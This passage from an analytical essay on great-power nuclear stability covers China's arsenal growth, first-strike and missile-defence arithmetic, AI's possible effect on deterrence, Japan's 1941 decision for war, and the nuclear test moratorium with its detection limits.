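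China has no comparable hope of disarming the United States. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, reports that roughly 1,800 are ready for use, many of them on submarines that China would have to find. The serious dispute is about whether China could retaliate after an American attack.

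### China's build-up

For most of its nuclear history, China could not have been sure of landing even one warhead on the United States. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and kept a small force for decades. It had only 18 silos for the DF-5, a liquid-fuelled ICBM. If each silo held one warhead, and the survival and interception rates were the same as in the first example, the expected number of detonations would be below one, and the chance of at least one would be 37 percent.

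The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argued in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) that China had relied on an attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of China's nuclear forces. He modelled surprise attacks on those forces at different dates and found China's ability to retaliate far from assured. But an American president with a 63 percent chance of complete success would still have more than one chance in three of losing a city, a risk that few disputes could justify. This kind of deterrent weakens as better satellites and sensors reduce the attacker's doubt.

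China has since built a much larger force. According to El Cronista, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and the low 600s through 2024. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 620 in 2026. Since March 2020, China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 more for the DF-5.

It is uncertain how many of these silos are in use. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading. They can match the Pentagon's warhead count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Corruption may have slowed progress, since American intelligence reported in 2024 that some silo lids did not work properly.

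The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China added about 20 in 2025, El Cronista reports, but China would need to add between 75 and 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. Past American projections are also a reason for caution, since the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and it had nowhere near that many even in 2020. The Pentagon has stopped repeating its projection of 1,500 by 2035. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, so it would need to produce more of both to build a much larger force.

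Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, disputes the view, common in Washington, that Beijing is trying to match the American arsenal. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang argues that since the 1960s the size of China's nuclear force has followed its leaders' views of who the main adversary is. On this account, a force that seemed sufficient against the Soviet Union looks too small against the United States. The China specialist Tong Zhao sees a more ambitious motive. In Semafor's summary of his view, Chinese leaders believed that looking weak invited American assertiveness, and they wanted to undermine the United States' confidence in its overall dominance.

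These motives would lead China to buy many of the same weapons at first, but they differ in when China would stop. If Beijing wants only a secure second strike, it can stop once enough warheads are likely to survive a first strike. If it wants to make the United States more cautious across Asia, it may have no stopping point. The present build-up does not show that Beijing seeks parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile.

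### Vulnerable in fact but not in policy

American officials admit that Chinese missiles can hit the United States. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) quotes Erickson, the naval scholar who summarised the Pentagon's report, as writing that the homeland is "not a sanctuary". But no administration has formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China as the basis of the relationship. That would mean saying that the United States cannot escape Chinese retaliation and will not try to.

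Washington is reluctant to declare its own cities permanently exposed to Chinese nuclear attack, mainly because of its allies. Japan relies on an American promise to risk nuclear war on its behalf, and after such a declaration Japanese leaders might wonder whether an American president would keep that promise. Officials also worry that a China sure of its nuclear deterrent might feel freer to blockade Taiwan, an effect known as the stability-instability paradox. Congress would be hostile too, since the declaration would sound like a concession and make it harder to justify spending on missile defence.

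Supporters of accepting vulnerability argue that the United States would give up nothing by doing so, because it is already vulnerable and Beijing can work that out without an American statement. When Washington refuses to accept its vulnerability, Chinese planners have reason to suspect that it hopes to escape it, and they can use that suspicion to justify more missiles. This seems right, but a statement alone would probably not change China's plans. A later president could withdraw it, and Chinese planners would pay more attention to the weapons the United States has than to what it says.

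### Whether a first strike could work

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis made the classic case that such a balance is secure. He argued that once both sides can retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither can protect its cities by defeating the other's army, so military superiority loses most of its value. If he is right, nuclear powers should avoid war with each other, even if one side adds a few hundred warheads.

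In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay for the research organisation RAND published in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon compared war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compared conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger rival. This gives weight to Beijing's claim that it cares more about Taiwan than Washington does, which is one reason for China to make its second strike secure.

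Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think Jervis's followers take the second strike too much for granted. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that better accuracy and sensors had made nuclear weapons much easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance in 2017.

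If the United States fired two such warheads at each of China's 350 new silos, it would destroy 96 percent of them and leave 14, using 700 of its roughly 1,800 ready warheads. Firing three at each would leave about three silos and use 1,050 warheads. Some silos might be empty, but the United States would have to hit them anyway. It would also have to find China's mobile launchers and submarines at the same time.

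China could also launch its missiles before the American warheads arrived. The Pentagon believes that Beijing is moving towards this practice, known as launch on warning, with new radars and probably five early-warning satellites. Kristensen and colleagues describe an exercise in November 2021 in which Chinese officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear whether the unit had nuclear weapons. Launch on warning would save many missiles from a first strike, but it would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

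Lieber and Press are therefore persuasive that fixed targets are vulnerable, but much less persuasive that a complete first strike could succeed. Their best point against Jervis is that China would have had little reason to build hundreds of silos if its leaders had thought a small deterrent permanently safe. Jervis's defenders can reply that the build-up restores the mutual vulnerability he described. Both may be right, in which case mutual vulnerability lasts only as long as governments keep paying to maintain it.

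### Golden Dome

American missile defence is the other threat to China's second strike. For years, Washington described its few dozen long-range interceptors as protection against states such as North Korea. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger system, later named Golden Dome, to defend the country against missiles from any adversary, including major powers. The plan includes interceptors in space. China's foreign ministry said the plan would turn space into a battlefield and damage the strategic balance, and urged Washington to abandon it.

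A defence too weak to stop a full Chinese attack could still undermine China's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. If the defence stopped 90 percent of warheads and China fired all 400, 40 would get through. If a first strike had already destroyed 95 percent of them, China would have 20 left to fire, and only two would get through. Washington may regard Golden Dome as purely defensive, but Chinese planners must consider how it could be combined with American missiles.

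China would need 2,000 warheads instead of 400 to keep the original ten expected detonations against such a defence. It could get the same result with 400 if it raised the share that survives from 5 to 25 percent, which is probably cheaper and gives Beijing another reason to adopt launch on warning. China has also worked on weapons that could go around a defence. In July 2021, it tested a glider that partly orbited the Earth and flew about 40,000 kilometres. The United States is a long way from a defence that stops 90 percent of a large attack, but China has to order its missiles years before it knows how well Golden Dome works.

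### When a conventional war reaches nuclear forces

The balance could fail even if neither government plans a first strike. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined what a conventional American campaign over Taiwan might do to China's nuclear forces. American forces would have good military reasons to attack Chinese missile bases, submarines and command networks, some of which also support China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was gradually disarming them, and use nuclear weapons while they still could.

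China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but according to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use them if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and reach the American bases on Guam. At least one brigade reportedly trains for both missions. American commanders trying to protect Guam could destroy nuclear missiles without knowing it, or mistake a conventional DF-26 launch for a nuclear attack.

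The build-up reduces part of this danger. The new silo fields lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, so a war over Taiwan need not threaten them. Kristensen and colleagues point out that leaders with a larger and safer arsenal may be less likely to overreact to the loss of a few launchers. China's submarines, which share a base on Hainan island in the far south, are more exposed.

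Losing a war may create stronger pressure to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024, CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Confronting Armageddon*, a study of 15 war games about a Taiwan conflict in which both sides could use nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese team's invasion was failing and defeat seemed to threaten Communist Party rule. Some games ended in a settlement and others in a general nuclear exchange. *Confronting Armageddon* concludes that Washington should prepare to offer Beijing a way to stop fighting without humiliation.

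This makes the conventional war games less reassuring for Americans, because China's leaders would be most tempted to gamble on using nuclear weapons in the runs where their landing fails. The Pentagon has similarly written that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. As with the blockade games, real leaders might be more cautious than the players. The danger of nuclear escalation should also discourage both governments from starting a conventional war, provided they think about it beforehand.

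### Whether AI could break the balance

Some writers on AI expect mutual vulnerability to end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists several who fear that advanced AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. In the arithmetic, AI would have to push s or g almost to zero. It might do so by combining faint traces from thousands of sonars, satellites and radars to find hidden launchers, or by guiding interceptors more quickly and accurately than current software can.

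Fearon doubts that it could do either reliably. A disarming strike must destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. It depends on thousands of pieces of hardware and many people working as planned, and nobody can rehearse it. Even if the attack needed only 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 percent. A very intelligent machine could improve the plan but could not test all of it, so a leader would have no good way to check the machine's forecast of success.

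The defender would also respond. It could build decoys and deceive the attacker's sensors, perhaps with AI of its own. Fearon notes that the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued it may be impossible for any computer to tell real launchers from false ones in so much data. If cyberattacks on command systems became more dangerous, governments could isolate those systems further from outside networks. A state that feared for its submarines could even move some of them to a large lake, out of reach of enemy ships.

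Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects a defender must track. A country that faced an impenetrable shield could deliver its bombs by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Smugglers bring large volumes of drugs into the United States despite great efforts to stop them, and a small nuclear device might be smuggled in the same way. These methods would preserve deterrence, but the world would be far more dangerous than it is now if rivals hid bombs in each other's cities.

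Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). They considered detecting launchers and submarines, cyberattacks on command systems, and missile defence, and thought AI was unlikely to remove the risk of devastating retaliation. They were more worried that governments would respond to uncertainty about AI by building more weapons or putting them on higher alert.

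Rendall and colleagues accept that countermeasures might work but are less willing to rely on them. They argue that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that a debate cannot guide policy if it allows AI to have any imaginable power. He concedes that some imaginable abilities, such as controlling the minds of a rival's leaders, would defeat every precaution, but says nuclear deterrence would then be one problem among many.

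Fearon assumes that a threatened state has time to respond, but responding can take years. China began its new silo fields in March 2020 and was still working on them in 2026. If AI gave one country a great advantage within months, its rival might not be able to dig, build and train quickly enough. The attacker would also face delays, because it would have to put new sensors into orbit or on the seabed and manufacture interceptors. The most worrying case is if better software makes existing sensors and missiles far more effective, because a rival would see little construction to warn it.

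On the evidence so far, Fearon has the stronger case about whether a leader could count on escaping retaliation. But step 1 concerns what leaders believe, and they could come to fear a first strike that would not work. As Geist and Lohn point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a state may not intend to use a new ability to track missiles, but its adversary cannot be sure of that. In a crisis, a government that feared losing its weapons would be more tempted to use them early. Fearon agrees that mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely danger than a planned first strike.

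### The end of New START and the Shenzhen declaration

No treaty now limits any of the three largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal. The United States can now put more warheads on its existing missiles, and some American planners want to do so partly because China has more silos to target. China could respond by adding more warheads of its own.

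On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, held the first meeting of the three countries' leaders, in Shenzhen, and adopted a "Declaration Toward Peace". They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as quoted in Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The rest of the declaration covered other subjects, including oil products and the International Criminal Court.

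The sentence about nuclear war dates from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated it in a joint statement on 3 January 2022. The five governments also said that they did not target their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state, and promised to maintain safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use. The reported terms of the Shenzhen declaration include neither commitment, but the three leaders adopted it in person and agreed to talk further.

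The 2022 statement shows the limits of such declarations. Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin soon put his nuclear forces on higher alert. This did not contradict the statement, because he was using the fear of nuclear war to keep other countries out of a conventional one. A leader can sincerely believe that a nuclear war is unwinnable and still exploit that belief in others. The Shenzhen declaration likewise leaves open whether its signatories think they could win a war that stayed conventional, so it supports only part of step 1.

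The leaders also committed themselves to "strategic stability", a term with two meanings. Kurita uses the technical sense, which concerns only first strikes and arms build-ups. At their 2026 summits, Trump and Xi adopted the broader phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", by which they mean steady relations in general. According to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, for example, Xi used his remarks in Shenzhen to ask for respect for each country's political system and territorial integrity, open trade, regular meetings, and consultation before any action on major sensitive issues.

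The two meanings of strategic stability are independent. Two governments may have secure nuclear forces or fear a first strike, whether or not they are on good terms. The broad meaning also allows Beijing to treat American support for Taiwan as a threat to strategic stability, although arms sales to the island do not endanger Chinese missiles. The relationship meets only one of the two conditions in the technical definition. Neither country could expect to gain from striking first, but China is expanding its arsenal and the United States is building defences against it. According to El Cronista, the White House said that Trump would press for nuclear reductions when he was in Shenzhen, but a senior official said beforehand that nobody expected a deal.

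## Japan's decision for war in 1941

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Within hours, Japan attacked the Philippines and British Malaya. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and Japan had no means of invading it. Several of the men who planned or approved the war had warned that Japan would struggle in a long war. According to step 2 of the argument, a government with such poor prospects should have held back.

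Officials in Washington reasoned the same way at the time. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Record (2009) argues that this confidence kept American policymakers from seeing how Japan might respond to economic pressure.

### The oil embargo

By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years without winning. It imported about 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States, which opposed the war. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had the only other large supply within reach. On 2 July, Japan's leaders decided to occupy southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could threaten the Indies, and accepted that this might lead to war with Britain and the United States.

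President Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. He meant to let some oil sales continue, because he expected a complete embargo to drive Japan to invade the Indies. But each purchase now required an export licence and a permit to release frozen dollars, and Acheson and other officials who wanted a harder policy refused every request. Roosevelt learned of this in August and let the embargo stand; historians still dispute why. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

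In return for restoring trade, Washington wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from Indochina and China. About 180,000 Japanese soldiers had died in China by then, and the army would not consider leaving China.

### Oil, ships and time

Japanese officials had a fairly clear idea of how long their oil would last. An army study early in 1941 estimated that Japan had enough oil and munitions for two years of war. According to Alexander's *The Descent to Pearl Harbor*, the army's planners still concluded that "we will manage by one means or another". In September, Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use.

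On 30 October, Suzuki presented a forecast of what would happen if Japan went to war in early December and captured the southern oilfields within four or five months. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, part of a series that former Japanese officers prepared after the war, gives his figures for oil production and stocks. The table shows these figures in millions of tons, along with the consumption they imply. Japan began with 8.4 million tons in stock.

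| Year of war | Oil from captured fields | Implied consumption | Left at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

At the end of the second year, Japan would have had enough oil for about 11 days. Even this depended on consumption falling during the war and on Japan replacing lost ships, which it failed to do. But waiting looked worse, because Suzuki expected Japan to run short by the middle of the second year of fighting if it delayed the war until March.

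The naval balance also gave Japan a reason to fight early. In late 1941, Japan's navy had 70 percent of the entire American navy's tonnage, and it had ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific to the Americans' three. Record reports that Japanese planners expected the tonnage ratio to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, as American shipyards completed a programme that Congress had approved in 1940. They were right to expect a steep decline, as the United States built 8,812 naval vessels during the war and Japan built 589.

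### The admirals' warnings

Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, at first opposed war. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, he told the Emperor after the embargo that the fleet had enough oil for 18 months of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised leaving the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington.

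By 6 September, Nagano was arguing for an early war if diplomacy failed, although he was still pessimistic about Japan's prospects. *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* records his speech that day to a conference of leaders in the Emperor's presence. He said that Japan could neither invade the enemy nor break the enemy's will to fight, and that it wanted above all to avoid a long war. Even a great victory at sea would not end the war, he said, because the Americans could fall back on their superior industry. But he also thought delay could be disastrous, because he expected American forces to be too strong to oppose by the second half of 1942.

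Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet, was gloomier. In 1940 he told the prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoe, that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence in what would follow. He also predicted that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. About two months before Pearl Harbor, he still said that Japan must not start a war "with so little chance of success".

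Yamamoto nevertheless conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor and threatened to resign when other naval officers thought it too risky. He believed that if Japan was going to seize South East Asia, it first had to cripple the American fleet.

### A war they hoped to limit

These men planned to seize the oil and other resources of South East Asia, fortify a ring of Pacific islands and make the Americans suffer heavy losses in taking each one. None of them planned to conquer the United States. Morton describes this as a war of limited objectives that Japan expected to end by negotiation. A paper for the September conference described an American surrender as almost impossible, but expressed the hope that Japanese victories or the fall of Britain might turn American opinion against the war.

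In Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013), the historian Eri Hotta called the decision a gamble. Japan's leaders expected the United States to offer terms after a heavy blow to its fleet, and had no plan for ending the war if it did not. Japan had also fought Russia in 1904 without such a plan, but President Theodore Roosevelt helped arrange the peace. In 1941, no comparable power was left to mediate.

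The attack made a settlement much less likely because it united Americans behind a total war. Some Japanese leaders had badly misjudged Americans. One rear admiral thought that a nation of immigrants would lose the will to fight after a severe early blow.

Japan's hope of a limited war makes the case a less direct test of step 2. Japanese leaders doubted they could win a full-scale war, but persuaded themselves that they might not have to fight one to the end. A Chinese government considering a blockade of Taiwan could make the same mistake.

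### From September to December

According to *The 6th Imperial Conference*, from JACAR, a Japanese archive of government documents, the September conference decided that Japan would finish its preparations by the end of October and go to war if Washington had not met its demands by early October. General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, thought Konoe had agreed to a war, but Konoe did not. On 24 September, the army and navy chiefs of staff asked for a final decision by 15 October. They were worried about oil and weather, and wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked.

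On 12 October, Konoe asked his ministers for more time to negotiate. Tojo refused to consider the withdrawal from China that a deal would require, and the navy minister would not take a side. Konoe resigned within days. Tojo succeeded him on 18 October with instructions from the Emperor to reconsider the whole question.

After another series of meetings, the leaders again chose to prepare for war while negotiating, and on 5 November they set the attack for early December. Their final offer was that Japan would advance no further in South East Asia and would leave southern Indochina. In return, the United States would resume oil sales and stop obstructing Japan's efforts to reach a settlement with China.

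American commanders wanted a temporary agreement because they needed time to strengthen the Philippines. Officials drafted one, but China protested bitterly and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, supported the protest. On 26 November, Secretary of State Cordell Hull instead gave Japan a note again demanding that it withdraw from China. The Japanese carriers had left for Hawaii that day, although they could still turn back if negotiations succeeded.

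At the last conference, on 1 December, Yoshimichi Hara, who usually spoke for the Emperor, said early victories were certain but a long war would be extremely difficult. He saw no alternative to war and consented, while the Emperor said nothing.

A temporary deal might have suited both sides, but it would not have removed the commitment problem. Japanese planners had written in September that the United States, once stronger, was "sure to demand more and more concessions". Washington also had reason to distrust Japan, which could use American oil to prepare its next conquest.

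### Why the doubters agreed

Historians disagree about how rational the decision was. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, thought it was broadly rational and resulted from a long debate between "two repugnant alternatives". Japan's leaders compared a war they might lose with a peace in which they expected to lose their empire anyway.

Hotta's account puts more weight on how Japan's leaders made the decision. She told a Carnegie Council audience that Konoe and other civilians agreed to warlike steps because they thought a diplomatic breakthrough would cancel them. Military leaders sounded bold to save face and to satisfy aggressive younger officers. The Emperor later said that he had feared a coup if he tried to prevent the war. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Hotta's book, describes her view that the complicated procedures left nobody feeling responsible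 for starting the war.

The army's conduct supports Hotta. The army had not seriously assessed the United States as an enemy because it regarded the Pacific as the navy's business. It saw no need to examine whether Japan could win as long as the navy did not openly say that victory was impossible. Navy leaders, who were competing with the army for money and influence, did not say this plainly.

Sagan is probably right that Japan's two main options both looked terrible, but its leaders gave too little thought to a third, which was to attack only the British and Dutch colonies. Roosevelt was unsure that Congress would go to war over those colonies, and in August the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote. Japanese army planners had favoured leaving the Philippines until last, to delay American entry. The Japanese navy objected that American forces there could cut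 Japan's supply lines, and it insisted that the United States would fight for Britain anyway. Roosevelt did promise the British in early December that the United States would fight, but after Pearl Harbor he no longer had to persuade Congress.

### When a declining state attacks

A simple model shows why a state may attack even when its prospects are poor. Let p<sub>1</sub> be its chance of winning a war now, p<sub>2</sub> its chance later, and c its cost of war in either case. It puts a weight of d on the future and 1 − d on the present. The most its rival can offer today is the whole prize, which is worth 1 − d because the rival cannot credibly promise to be as generous later. Once the rival is stronger, it need concede only p<sub>2</sub> − c, the value of war to the weaker state at that point. The declining state therefore attacks now if:

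**p<sub>1</sub> − c > (1 − d) + d × (p<sub>2</sub> − c)**

The last bracket cannot fall below zero, because the state can always give up the prize without fighting.

Suppose that p<sub>1</sub> is 0.5, c is 0.1 and d is 0.9. War now is worth 0.40. If the state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1, waiting is worth 0.10, so it attacks. If it expects its chance to fall only to 0.45, waiting is worth 0.415, so it holds back. The state attacks if it expects its chance to fall below about 0.43, so even a modest decline can lead to war.

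A state may attack a rival even when it expects to lose, if it expects its odds to be worse later. For example, a state with a 0.3 chance of winning now and a 0.1 chance later values war at 0.20 and waiting at 0.10, so it attacks. Japan had even less reason to wait than this state, because the United States was demanding that Japan give up territory instead of offering it the whole prize.

If c rises to 0.45, war now is worth 0.05 at even odds and waiting is worth 0.10, so the state does not attack whether its later chance of winning is 0.1 or 0.45. This is the argument for nuclear deterrence, that even a state in steep decline will wait if war would be destructive enough.

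But the model assumes that giving in is never worse than losing the prize. Nagano told the September conference that surrendering without a struggle would mean "spiritual as well as physical ruin", and that Japan would rather go down fighting. If leaders value giving in at −0.2 and expect their chance of winning to fall to 0.1, waiting is worth 0.1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = −0.08. They would then attack even at a cost of 0.45.

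Nuclear weapons can still deter such leaders if the expected losses are large enough. Most of Japan's leaders did not expect the destruction that followed, although Yamamoto foresaw some of it. American and Chinese leaders know far more about what a nuclear war would do to their cities.

### Oil then and AI chips now

Some writers compare the oil embargo with American controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022. In both cases, the United States and its partners restricted a vital input that they largely controlled. Both policies also work through licences, which officials can refuse more often than a president intends, as Acheson did.

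Japanese planners expected their navy to weaken relative to the American navy the longer they waited. Chinese leaders would also expect their chance of winning a war to fall if they believed that an American lead in AI would soon become lasting military superiority. At present, however, China's navy and nuclear arsenal are growing, so its leaders have more reason to wait than Japan's did.

China also depends less on foreign chips than Japan did on foreign oil. Oil is used up when it is burned, but a chip can work for years, so a cut-off would not shut down the computers China already has. They would fall behind newer ones, a slower and less certain loss. Suzuki told his colleagues that Japan could not make enough synthetic fuel to meet its needs, whereas China makes its own AI chips. These are less capable than the best foreign ones, but Chinese engineers can partly compensate by using more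 of them or writing more efficient software.

Invading Taiwan would be a poor way for China to end its chip shortage. Japan could capture oil wells and repair them, but Taiwan's factories, which make most of the world's most advanced chips, need foreign machines, materials and expertise that China would probably lose by invading. The war games on a blockade also suggested that the factories would soon lack electricity. Yet the export controls weaken one restraint on China, because if it cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories.

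Nuclear weapons are the most important difference. Chinese leaders would risk American nuclear retaliation to escape a chip embargo only if it frightened them far more than the oil embargo frightened Japan's leaders. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how likely a full-scale war is, but it is a good reason not to assume, as Acheson did, that a weaker rival will accept the pressure. If Beijing came to fear a decisive American lead in AI, it would more probably try something smaller than war, such as sabotaging American AI projects.

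## The halt in nuclear test explosions since 1996

The last US nuclear test explosion was in September 1992, and China's last acknowledged one was in July 1996. That September, both governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. Neither has ratified it, and it is not in force. Yet both have gone thirty years without an acknowledged test, despite repeated confrontations over Taiwan and a large Chinese nuclear build-up. This is the best evidence for step 3, the claim that two rivals can settle on a limit without a binding treaty.

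The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT") counts 35 that have. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests.

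The nuclear weapons expert Ankit Panda, quoted in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), said in February 2026 that the world was in its longest period without a test since 1945. The last full-scale test was North Korea's in 2017.

### Why both governments stopped

The United States had already learned a great deal from more than 1,000 tests, while Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, counts 45 known Chinese tests. American scientists have since maintained their warheads with computer simulations, laboratory experiments and underground explosions that involve weapon components but set off no nuclear chain reaction. If both countries resumed testing, China would probably learn more from each explosion because it has less data. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists broadly agreed that if the United States resumed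 full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

China's restraint is harder to explain, because a country that has done fewer tests has more to gain from new ones. China kept testing while diplomats negotiated the treaty and stopped less than two months before signing it. The timing suggests that it first finished the warheads it most wanted. After that, a general halt would limit American progress on new warheads while setting back China's own only modestly.

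Each government also expects others to match a breach. When Russia withdrew its ratification, it promised not to test as long as the United States did not test either. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov repeated that Moscow would answer any country's test with proportionate countermeasures. Step 5 requires this kind of penalty. A government can believably threaten to test in return because testing gives it useful data and does not start a war.

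An open test would also damage a country's reputation, since 188 states have signed the treaty. China appears to care about this. When American officials accused it in 2026 of conducting a small secret test, it denied the charge and declared its support for the treaty, rather than claiming that small tests were acceptable.

### How the world detects a test

Since 1997, the CTBTO, a treaty organisation in Vienna, has been building a global network to monitor for nuclear tests. It has certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities, which use four detection methods.

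| Method | Planned facilities | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves travelling through rock |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low sounds in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. Analysts can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing the two kinds of wave, but this doesn't show whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical. For that they need radioactive traces, such as xenon gas seeping from the ground, and a well-sealed test may release too little to detect.

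The network sends its data to every country that has signed, so a government doesn't have to rely on American intelligence to know whether another state has conducted a large test. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and has kept them running and sending data to Vienna since it withdrew its ratification, as the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the journalist Elena Chernenko (Черненко, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*).

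*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) puts the detection threshold of the organisation's monitoring network at about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six North Korean tests. Floyd said in April that the CTBTO is "way less confident" below that size, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Analysts can detect smaller explosions near old test sites by comparing a new signal with recordings of past explosions there. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, two specialists at an American weapons laboratory, who thought this method might reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less.

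The tests that the network might miss are also less useful. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, found that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and the development of simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, a country could also test improved designs and check that compact weapons work. Testing a powerful modern warhead near its full yield would require an explosion far above the detection threshold. A government therefore has little to gain from cheating unless it can hide a fairly large explosion.

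### Zero yield and muffled explosions

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not define the term. In a statement published by the CTBTO (2019), a group of eminent advisers stressed that all the signatories share a "Zero-Yield" understanding. Under this understanding, the ban covers any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

In a chain reaction, each atom that splits causes an average of k others to split. If k is 0.9, each generation is smaller than the last, and 1,000 initial splits lead to about 10,000 in total. If k is 1.1, the number of splits per generation grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 generations. The signatories allow subcritical experiments, in which k is below 1, but a supercritical experiment, in which k is above 1, breaks the ban even if the scientists stop it early.

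The line at k = 1 marks a difference in kind, of the sort Schelling favoured. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers first proposed allowing small tests, with limits ranging from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to a few hundred tonnes, before they settled on zero. But the line is very hard to observe. A test that barely crosses it can release less energy than the ordinary explosives that set it off, so distant instruments cannot distinguish it from a legal experiment.

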